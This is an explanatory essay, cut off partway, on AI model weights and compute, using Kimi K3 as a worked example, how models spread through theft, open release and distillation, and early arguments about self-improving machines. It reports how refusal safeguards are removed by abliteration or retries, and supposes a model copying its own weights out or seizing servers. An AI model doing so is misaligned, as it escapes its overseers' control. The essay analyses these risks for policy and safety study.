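# Access to AI model weights and compute, and whether one copy of a model could sustain self-improvement

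## What model weights are, what it takes to run them, and what "one copy" means

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which hold most of what a developer gains from an expensive training run. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable hardware can run the model, even without the developer's consent. Governments and AI companies therefore argue over who should have access to the weights of the most capable models and to the chips needed to run them. AI systems now also do part of the work of building better AI systems, so a single copy that was stolen or running unsupervised might keep improving itself without a large company behind it.

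A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of an English word. To write, the model's software converts the text so far into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. Training runs the model over trillions of tokens, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as coding and conversation, a stage called post-training. After that, they usually leave the weights unchanged, and running the model to produce outputs is called inference.

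Training and inference both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Engineers measure it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. Developers also need research compute for the experiments that show which ideas are worth using in a full training run.

The weights file does not include the training code, the training data or what the developer learned from failed experiments. Those stay with the developer unless someone publishes or steals them too. For example, anyone may download the weights of Kimi K3, but NVIDIA, which hosts the model, lists the size of its text training data and how the developer collected it as "undisclosed". The file also does nothing on its own. Its holder, meaning whoever controls the file and the hardware, needs software that runs inference and, for longer work, a harness, which is the set of instructions, tools and memory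 that let a model act as an agent.

### Three readings of "one copy"

People who speak of one copy of a model may mean one running instance, a single process that works through a single stream of tasks. They may mean one stored file, from which the holder can run as many instances at once as they have chips for. Or they may mean that only one project has the model, even if that project keeps the file in a dozen data centres.

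The claim that one copy could keep improving itself means different things depending on whether "copy" refers to an instance, a file or a project. If it refers to an instance, the claim is about what that instance could achieve alone. If it refers to a file, the claim is about what all the instances the holder's chips can run could achieve. If it refers to a project, the claim also covers much besides the file, including staff, unpublished methods, research compute and a head start over rivals. So we can learn rather little about a thief who holds the same file from evidence that a large laboratory has sped up its research with its own model. Strictly, a "copy" is the stored file, and how much work a holder can get out of it depends on hardware.

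### A worked example: Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, came out in October, and its weights followed in early November. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a post-trained version of K3 that used substantially more post-training compute. The two models are the same size, so K3's better-documented figures can be used for both. However, 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, notes that some layers of K3.1 Pro handle long texts with a more efficient mechanism, so its speeds may differ.

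Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. The model uses a design called mixture of experts. Most of its weights sit in 896 separate blocks, the experts, and the model selects 16 of them for each token. The next token may need a different 16, so the hardware has to keep all 2.8 trillion weights in memory. The arithmetic for each token uses only the active weights, about one twenty-seventh of the total.

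Moonshot trained K3 to work with weights of 4 bits, or half a byte, each, which implies a file of about 1.4 terabytes. The cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 terabytes, split into 96 pieces. 4-bit formats also store scaling numbers, and developers commonly leave some parts of a model at higher precision, which may explain the difference. The download would fit on a two-terabyte portable drive and take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection.

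Running it is harder. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a widely used open-source inference program, gives the minimum as one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, where the model "can barely fit", or sixteen of the older B200s. These are data-centre chips, well beyond what a home computer has. Each instance also needs memory for its own working record of the text it is processing, so the memory left over after loading the weights limits how many instances can run at once.

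vLLM's developers measured 111 tokens a second, or roughly 80 words, with one user on eight chips of the B300's generation. Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, raised that to 331. Better software has since raised the speed again. 杨 (2026), in *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理*, reports that NVIDIA engineers, with AI agents helping to write the code, reached 842 tokens a second on sixteen chips, compared with 370 for vLLM's launch version on the same number of chips and with the same weights.

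Whoever holds the weights can use the same hardware to run many workers at once instead of one fast one. To produce a token, the chips must fetch the active weights from memory, and for a single user this takes much of the time. When the chips process many users' tokens together, one fetch can serve several of them, so total output rises but each user's text arrives more slowly. The cloud company Lambda tested K3 with 32 simultaneous requests on two eight-chip B200 machines, the minimum for that generation of chip. The machines produced 298 tokens a second in total. Each request received 9.32 tokens a second, or about seven words, which is still faster than most people read.

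Hyperstack ran K3 on rented chips for $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day. That was a spot price, the discounted rate for machines that the owner may reclaim at short notice. A small business or a modestly successful criminal group could afford to run a copy of K3 at that price. If the system handled 32 tasks at once, as Lambda's did, each task would cost around $48 a day. The two companies may have used different chips, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

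### The same file as one worker and as a workforce

Nothing in the file limits how many instances its holder can run, so a holder with a hundred times the hardware can run a hundred times as many instances from the same file. The table scales Lambda's result in proportion to the amount of hardware, and the larger holdings are hypothetical.

| Chips available (B200) | Instances at once | Words written per day |
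|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32 | 19 million |
| 1,600 | 3,200 | 1.9 billion |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 120 billion |

A small holder probably gets less output from each chip than a large operator does. Someone with a single machine has to fit the whole model on it, which leaves little memory for serving users. An operator with many machines can spread the model's experts across them so that each chip has a narrower job, and vLLM describes setups of this kind that exceed 2,000 tokens a second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports 6,083 tokens a second per chip on agentic coding work, with each user still receiving 50 tokens a second. Lambda's machines handled about 93 tokens a second per chip, counting text read as well as text written. The gap between these results doesn't cleanly measure the advantage of size, because the tests used different chips and workloads and may not count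 tokens in the same way. The chip generation alone makes a large difference. CoreWeave, another cloud company, found that with 32 requests at once, a GB300 chip processed about three times as many tokens a minute as a GB200, the previous generation.

There is a more general way to see how large a workforce a developer has at hand when training ends. It rests on two rules of thumb. Write N for the number of active weights and D for the number of tokens in the training data. In inference each active weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token costs about 2N operations. Training has to do the same forward calculation and then work backwards through the layers to find how each weight should change, which costs about twice as much again. That makes 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run. Now suppose the developer spends the same amount of compute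 on inference:

6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The compute used for one training run could thus generate about three times as many tokens as the model trained on. A bigger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run, so N cancels out and the ratio is the same for models of any size.

Moonshot has not published D for K3, so this calculation uses another model. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) documents a much smaller mixture-of-experts model with about 3 billion active weights, whose main training stage used 17.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that stage took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The same compute would generate 52.5 trillion tokens, which would take one instance about 33,000 years at a continuous 50 tokens a second. If the training took three months (a figure chosen only for illustration), the same chips could then run about 130,000 such instances for the next three months.

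Real systems fall short of this, some by a wide margin. Chips that train a model process huge batches and stay fairly busy, while chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. By the 2N rule, Lambda's sixteen chips performed about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, less than one per cent of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The rule also leaves out the extra work that long texts require, and an agent that reads a hundred pages to write one spends most of its tokens on reading. The 3D figure is best treated as an upper limit for a well-run operation. Even a tenth of it would give the developer in the example 13,000 workers that don't need rest on the day training finished.

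A thief who copied that developer's file would get none of those chips. With one rented machine, the thief could run a few dozen instances, each as capable as the developer's own. A state with large data centres could come much closer to the number the developer runs. If the system itself held the copy and ran unsupervised, its hardware would still limit how many instances it could run, however capable each one was.

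The number of instances is also an imperfect measure of research capacity. Thousands of instances of one model are likely to share its blind spots and have the same ideas, and they cannot split up a job whose steps must be done in order. Instances that write code also need chips to test it on, and chips used for experiments are not available to run more instances.

### Self-improvement and its stronger relatives

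Writers on AI that builds AI use several terms as though they were interchangeable. The broadest is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Ord (2026) applies the term whether a model edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, even if people still do almost all of the work or the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense recursive self-improvement is already under way, since AI writes code for new AI systems. Other writers reserve the term for a technology that has completely automated its own improvement, and many disagreements about whether it has "started" result from this difference in definition.

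AI research is fully automated when AI systems do all of it and no human contribution is necessary. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), distinguishes automated research from automatable research. Research is automatable once AI, working on its own, can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might have AI that can do this and still employ human researchers, because regulation requires it or because organisations change slowly.

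Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress speeds up by itself while human labour and compute stay fixed. An intelligence explosion is more extreme. The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965 for what would follow once a machine surpassed humans at every intellectual activity, including machine design. Cunningham and colleagues define it in a strict mathematical sense, as capabilities going to infinity in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. According to Ord, people who use such mathematical models think the models describe part of the path well but break down before the end.

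AI can help with research for years without taking it over. It may write nearly all of the code while people still choose which experiments are worth running, and if that judgement proves hard to automate, the pace of research will still depend on human researchers. The developments these terms describe therefore need not lead from one to the next, as Good assumed when he wrote that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion once machines could design better machines.

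Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If each improvement makes an automated laboratory's AI researchers 10 per cent more productive, but the next improvement of the same size takes 30 per cent more work to find, the laboratory will slow down with every round even though it employs no humans. Economists have seen ideas become harder to find in fields from agriculture to semiconductors. Shortages of data or research compute could also slow the laboratory down. Progress could also accelerate without full automation, if the number of people at work stayed fixed while the AI systems around them improved fast enough.

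Acceleration can also stop well short of an explosion. The conditions that produce it may hold for a time and then lapse, which would give a growth spurt. Ord shows, too, that progress can outrun any steady percentage rate indefinitely without ever heading for infinity at a fixed date. Progress that did head for infinity at a fixed date would need something more: the generation time, meaning the time from one system to its improved successor, would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. (The growth equations belong with the question of whether improvement would speed up with compute held fixed.)

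Ord also distinguishes between running more AI workers on the same hardware and making each worker more intelligent, which bears directly on a holder with a fixed stock of chips. Much recent modelling treats the amount of AI labour as compute multiplied by efficiency, and asks how fast efficiency could rise. Growth in such a model comes only from the number of workers the hardware supports, which rose on a small scale when engineers more than doubled K3's speed in three months. Ord calls this growth in workers an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and treats it as a lower bound on what might happen, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

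## How models spread, and what developers can no longer do once they have

Most people who use a leading AI model never have a copy of its weights. They type into an app, or their software sends requests over a paid connection called an API, and the model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents. As long as the model runs only on those machines, the developer can refuse to serve a customer or a whole country, monitor what people ask for, patch a safeguard once someone finds a way around it, and withdraw the model altogether. It can also limit the number of instances, since each one runs on its chips.

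The US government relied on these powers in 2026. Anthropic offers one model in two versions, Claude Mythos for approved users and Claude Fable, which has stronger safeguards, for the general public. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and gained access to the model's hacking abilities, and that the government then temporarily placed export controls on both versions. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Neither order would have had much effect if outsiders had already downloaded the weights.

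A copy of a model's weights includes only some of the model's safeguards. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the weights, so a copy includes its effects. The programs that screen requests, the logs that staff review and the account bans are part of the developer's service and don't come with the weights.

Someone can get a model's weights by stealing them or because the developer publishes them, and the developer then has no control over that copy. Someone can also build a similar model, either independently or with the help of distillation or leaked know-how. The developer never has control over that model, though it keeps control of its own.

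| Channel | What the new holder gets | What the new holder still needs | Can the developer regain control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The weights, and anything else the thief took | Chips and staff, usually training code and data | Only by finding and wiping every copy |
| Public release | The weights, often with a technical report and some software | Chips and staff, usually training data | No |
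| Distillation | A model's answers, to use as training examples | A model to train, chips, training code, staff | It can block accounts, but cannot take back the answers |
| Leaked insights | Methods that save compute or improve results | Chips, data, and staff who can apply the methods | No, though a court may restrain a company that uses them |
| Independent reproduction | Nothing, except the knowledge that it can be done | Everything | It never had control of the new model |

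### Theft

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft for some time. The developer continues to serve its customers and keeps all five powers over its own service, but it has none of them over the stolen copy.

To regain control, the developer would have to find every machine that holds the file and get someone with legal authority to wipe it. That might work against a criminal group that rents chips from a cloud company, but it would not work against a state that keeps the file in its own data centre. Even after a successful raid, nobody can be sure that no copies remain. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them online, and takedown requests did not stop the file from circulating.

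How far a stolen model spreads depends on who steals it. States are the hardest thieves to keep out, according to the research institute RAND's security scale, but they have good reason to keep the model to themselves, because publishing it would also help their rivals. Criminals might sell it, and anyone who posts it online makes it publicly available. If a model copied its own weights to outside machines, the developer would be in the same position as after any other theft, except that there would be no person to arrest.

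### Public release

A developer that publishes weights gives up all five powers over every downloaded copy. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the government, describes this loss as permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The developer can still shut down its own hosted version or publish a safer one, but people can keep using the old file.

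Moonshot's own chips limited how many instances of Kimi K3 could run until the company published the model's weights. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once it published the weights later that month, any company with suitable hardware could run more instances.

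Moonshot kept some legal rights over K3. TechInformed reports that the licence lets people use, change and pass on the model, but requires some companies that sell access to it to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Products above certain thresholds of users or revenue must carry its branding. Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Moonshot has some ability to enforce these terms against a cloud company with a registered address, but very little against a criminal group.

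The Decoder reports that, along with the weights, Moonshot also published a technical report, fast code for part of the model's arithmetic, software that moves data between the model's experts, and tools for running many agents. Like most developers, Moonshot did not release the training data. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which adds the training data and code so that others can reproduce the model. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. People who download such a model can run it and train it further, but they can't check everything that went into it.

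A model's refusal training is stored in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can remove it. They can train the model a little more on examples in which it complies. They can also use a method called abliteration, which finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edits the weights to suppress it. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal of the counter-terrorism centre at West Point, reports that in the pilot of a new counter-terrorism benchmark, abliterated models had almost no guardrails left. Often, getting past a refusal doesn't require changing the weights. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers simply tried again a few times.

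### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing a skill before release

A developer that can't patch a model after release may try to leave out a dangerous skill beforehand. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and published a comparison of the model with and without the change.

As Moonshot put more compute into post-training, the model grew steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes two causes that the company identified: it had mixed security material into the general data at a middle stage of training, and it had included security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

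It then gave both versions an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the usual protections switched on. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts. The released version still solved 81 per cent, though its failure rate was twice as high, at 19 per cent rather than 9.5. K3 had solved only 33.3 per cent (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

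Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*), though it did not promise a harmless model. By the company's own figures, the cut helped with that aim, at least among open models. It lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above to below the 85.7 per cent that DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored on the same test.

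AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the released model with a leading closed model as of June 2026. AISI tested both on three new simulated company networks with stronger defences than it had used before. Neither model completed the hardest one. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify it. Each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Moonshot cannot monitor how people use K3.1 Pro or block them, as Anthropic can with Mythos.

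A holder could also try to train the missing skill back in. This is harder than removing refusals because it takes suitable data, chips and some expertise, but a state has all of these, and the public record of past software flaws is large. This filtering probably delays weaker attackers more than strong ones, and judging by Moonshot's numbers, it doesn't delay anyone very much.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

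The best closed models stay ahead of anything the public can download, and the size of that lead gives a rough idea of how long developers control a new capability. Raschka (2026) measured the lead in days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* For each major open release, he took the model's score on an index that combines many tests, then found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

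K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. K3.1 Pro scored 337, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, while the newest version, Fable 5.2, led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier flagship releases started 71 to 130 days behind, so these figures are not evidence that open models are about to catch up.

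Epoch AI, a research group, averages the delay between closed and open models over time instead of measuring it at each release. For every day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average delay was four months. This method favours open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in just 5 per cent of the resampled datasets that Epoch uses to represent uncertainty. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the delay rose to six months.

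Even six months may be too short an estimate of the gap. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public tests. Both Epoch and Raschka also leave out models that laboratories have built but not released. Comparing models over several years is difficult too. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each benchmark reflects the period when it was designed. Once open and closed models both score near the top of an old test, it can no longer show a gap between them.

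Mozilla estimated that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months, based on the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. In its fit, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in less than a year. The other measures don't support that forecast. Epoch's estimate of four months, for example, was slightly longer than the three months it had found for 2023 to October 2025.

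The lag also varies by skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was about six months behind overall but only four months behind in hacking. AISI put the hacking lag at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In December it found that the gap had "broadly held". Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in October at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for reading furniture-assembly photographs, a test of visual reasoning.

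By late 2026, the public could download models roughly as capable as the best closed models of three to seven months earlier. A criminal group that can wait a few months doesn't need to steal a released closed model, because it will be able to download something similar for free. Theft makes more sense for a state that doesn't want to wait, or that wants a model its developer has never released.

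### Distillation through paid access

Open models may follow closed ones so closely because their developers learn from the closed models. In distillation, someone buys access to a strong model, sends it many questions and trains another model on the answers. Worked solutions are especially useful because they show the steps as well as the result. The buyer doesn't get the strong model's weights, training code or original data, and still needs a capable model to train and the chips and staff to train it. The new model also learns mainly what the buyer thought to ask about and the stronger model answered.

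Since the questions go through the developer's own service, the developer can look for suspicious patterns and close the accounts, but it can't retrieve answers the buyer has already saved. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct campaigns may be easy enough to stop, but firms can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Those conversations were ordinary use when they took place, so they may look like it to the developer.

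In a September 2026 advisory, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as the targets. Townsend's *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which covers the same advisory, describes distillation as an attack that captures a model's reasoning as well as its outputs. Martindale reports that China responded by warning of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal,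 though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

Sources disagree about how much of the catch-up distillation explains. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and none offered a measurement.

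Kimi K3 is the case with the most public detail. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. Government testers found K3 much weaker at hacking than expected from its general scores, and The Decoder took this as some support for the accusation. This is presumably because Fable's safeguards block hacking requests, so a model trained on its answers would learn its coding skills but not its hacking skills.

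K3.1 Pro complicates this account. It is K3 with more post-training, and by Moonshot's figures its hacking score rose from 33.3 to 81 per cent in about three months, even with security data removed. If K3's weakness was a sign of copying, Moonshot overcame it quickly, apparently through its own reinforcement learning. The dates also count against the strongest version of the accusation. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 came out around 9 June, about five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3. In that time Moonshot could have added Fable's answers to the last stage of training, but it could hardly have built the whole model around them. It may also have used earlier Claude models.

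In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that distillation from Claude clearly accounts for some of K3's gains but nowhere near all of them, and he credits many to the model's size. That seems the best reading of the evidence so far, but nobody has published a comparison with a K3 trained without any Claude outputs, which would settle the question.

### Leaked insights and independent reproduction

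An algorithmic insight may fit on a page, and it can leave a laboratory in a stolen document or in the memory of someone who changes jobs. The developer loses no control over its own model and can perhaps sue a company that uses the method, but it can't make anyone forget how the method works.

The value of an insight depends on the recipient's hardware. Moonshot claims that K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much capability from each unit of compute, and it has published the technical report. If the claim holds for other developers, a company that adopts the design would gain about as much as it would from having 2.5 times as many chips. A small criminal group would gain almost nothing, because it couldn't afford the training run even at 60 per cent less. For a large laboratory or a state, leaked methods could be more useful than stolen weights, which provide one finished model but not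 the means to train a better one.

Even if nothing leaks, other developers eventually reach the same level, and they can do it with less compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 on Epoch's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. Its training run used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Running a model at a given level also takes less hardware over time. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year or less.

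Such reproduction is rarely fully independent. DeepSeek's engineers could read years of published research, and they knew from GPT-4 that the result was possible. But a developer that reaches a capability this way already has the code, data, chips and staff that produced it. Someone who steals a model's weights may have a better model for a while, but a company that trained its own is far better placed to build the next one, and the original developer has no control over whether it does.

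### The dispute over open release

Open release, unlike theft and leaks, has many public defenders, who value it partly because the developer gives up control. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which offers companies little profit, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava on a phone without a signal. They can use these models without a company's permission, and no company can switch the models off. Despite its warnings, AISI also lists benefits: organisations can keep their data on their own machines, adapt a model to their work, and rely on a version that its developer can't change or retire.

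Competition lowers prices. Running one of AISI's simulated attacks with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with the closed Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was less capable on that test, however. Access to weights also helps outsiders scrutinize models. AISI can test a closed model through its developer, but some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires the weights.

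The argument about gatekeepers is weaker for the largest models. Few people have the hardware to run a model of K3's size, so most users will still go through a company that hosts it. But they can choose among several hosts, and no host can take the model away from another host's customers.

Critics answer that mistakes with a published model are permanent. If a closed model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer thought, the developer can restrict it the same day. In October 2026, Epoch reported that its researchers had used GLM 5.3, an open model, to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes, which Firefox's developers publish in the browser's source code before users receive the update. The developer of a closed model could watch for requests like these and ban the people who make them, but Z.ai, which developed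 GLM 5.3, can't do so once the weights are published.

Defenders can use the same models, though. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions. A company under attack can run an open model privately, without a provider refusing its requests because they look like hacking. Supporters of open release can also argue that it rarely introduces a new danger, since closed models have usually had the same ability for months. They can add that one developer's restraint achieves little while its rivals publish, as when DeepSeek's higher-scoring model stayed online despite Moonshot's cut to K3.1 Pro.

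Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware gang can. This also seems to be the strongest reply to the argument from delay. A lead of several months protects people only if defenders use it to repair their systems, and those with the oldest software and the fewest staff will be the last to do so. One developer's restraint may well achieve little, but every developer can say the same about itself, so the point supports a common rule as much as it supports publishing.

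People on both sides of the debate over open weights have money at stake. Dean Ball, who has called a world dominated by open weights "a dystopian hellscape", works for OpenAI, which earns most of its income from closed models. Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

The case for openness is also stronger for software security than for biology. An AI system that finds a software flaw can often help to fix it, and the fix can be sent out as an update. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, there is no comparable fix, and vaccines take far longer to reach people than a browser patch does. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it tested for comparison, and anyone who has the weights can try to remove the remaining safeguards.

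## The argument that one copy is enough

A thief who only runs a stolen model has a short-lived advantage, because the public can usually download a model about as capable within three to seven months. But if the copy can improve itself, the thief can use it to start a research programme and may never need anything more from the developer.

The idea that one machine could sustain self-improvement is decades older than language models. I. J. Good, who had been the chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine is good enough, "it can be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an explosion will "clearly" follow. In his better-known 1965 version, he argued that a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people could,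 because designing machines is an intellectual activity. As Ord points out, the argument assumes that this step repeats, with each new machine designing the next.

Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, but Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes it. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

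Good didn't say how much better each machine would be than the last, and a lot depends on that. If the first redesign makes a machine 10 per cent better, the next 5 per cent, the next 2.5 and so on, then even an endless series of redesigns would produce a machine only about 21 per cent better than the original. He also wrote of "the first ultraintelligent machine" as though one would be enough, without explaining why its owner would stay ahead of whoever built the second.

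### Hanson and Yudkowsky on small projects

Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated that gap in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the best ones to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

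The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would speed up the building of further tools, and then led a skilled team that tried it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had broken up. Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he could have seen modern software. Good tools need "thousands of small insights" besides the few big ones, and those usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson's best point is that if AI is like other tools in this respect, one project can't outgrow a world that is making most of the improvements.

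Hanson accepted that a single competitor could pull far ahead under some conditions. This is more likely if quality depends on a few crucial choices, if past wins make the next win easier, if a valuable resource is easy to seize and defend, and if competitors learn little about one another's work. He noted that our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form on Earth, but that farming and industry produced no such winner. He attributed the lack of a winner in those two cases mainly to leaks of information and shared standards.

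A small group may have obtained its copy of a model through a leak, but its rivals can use leaks too.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He also added that a single AI might take over all the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AIs. He thought recursivity and the advantage from past wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why past wins should help AIs more than they help human teams with good tools.

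Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person in 2011 and came no closer to agreement. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* reproduces a summary in which Hanson thinks it quite unlikely that one AI team could find a design so powerful that it goes from tiny to ruling the world within a few weeks. Katja Grace (2014) quotes him in *Superintelligence 7* as saying that in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice of architecture make a huge difference, compared with other reasonable choices.

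### Returns on thinking

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast the disagreement as one about returns on investment. An AI system uses its intellectual work to produce better algorithms or more and faster chips, which then allow it to do more work. The disagreement is over how much more work each round makes possible.

Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split other atoms, and k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. In Chicago k was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. If a small share of the neutrons had not come out late, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k. Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, but the figures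 show why the time each round takes matters as much as the gain in each round.

He then described three possible outcomes. In the "fizzle", each equal gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only a little more than one. In the "combustion", AI speeds up the world economy, but any single AI is so small compared with billions of people that most progress still comes from everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

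Yudkowsky defended the third outcome, the explosion, with an argument from human history. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had needed for the previous step, which suggests that the returns on better brains did not fall steeply. People later invented farming, science and computers, but could not use these advances to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected it to grow much faster than human civilisation has. It could start at once by rewriting its own software, or by buying or stealing time on other people's servers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

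This version of the argument matters most for copied weights, because the system begins with software and whatever hardware it can reach. It could also apply to more than one running instance, since Yudkowsky used the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and thousands of instances of one model could be such a group.

### Bostrom's equation and the leader's advantage

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the argument to a much wider audience. His model of how fast a machine improves fits on one line, as Grace sets it out in *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book:

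rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

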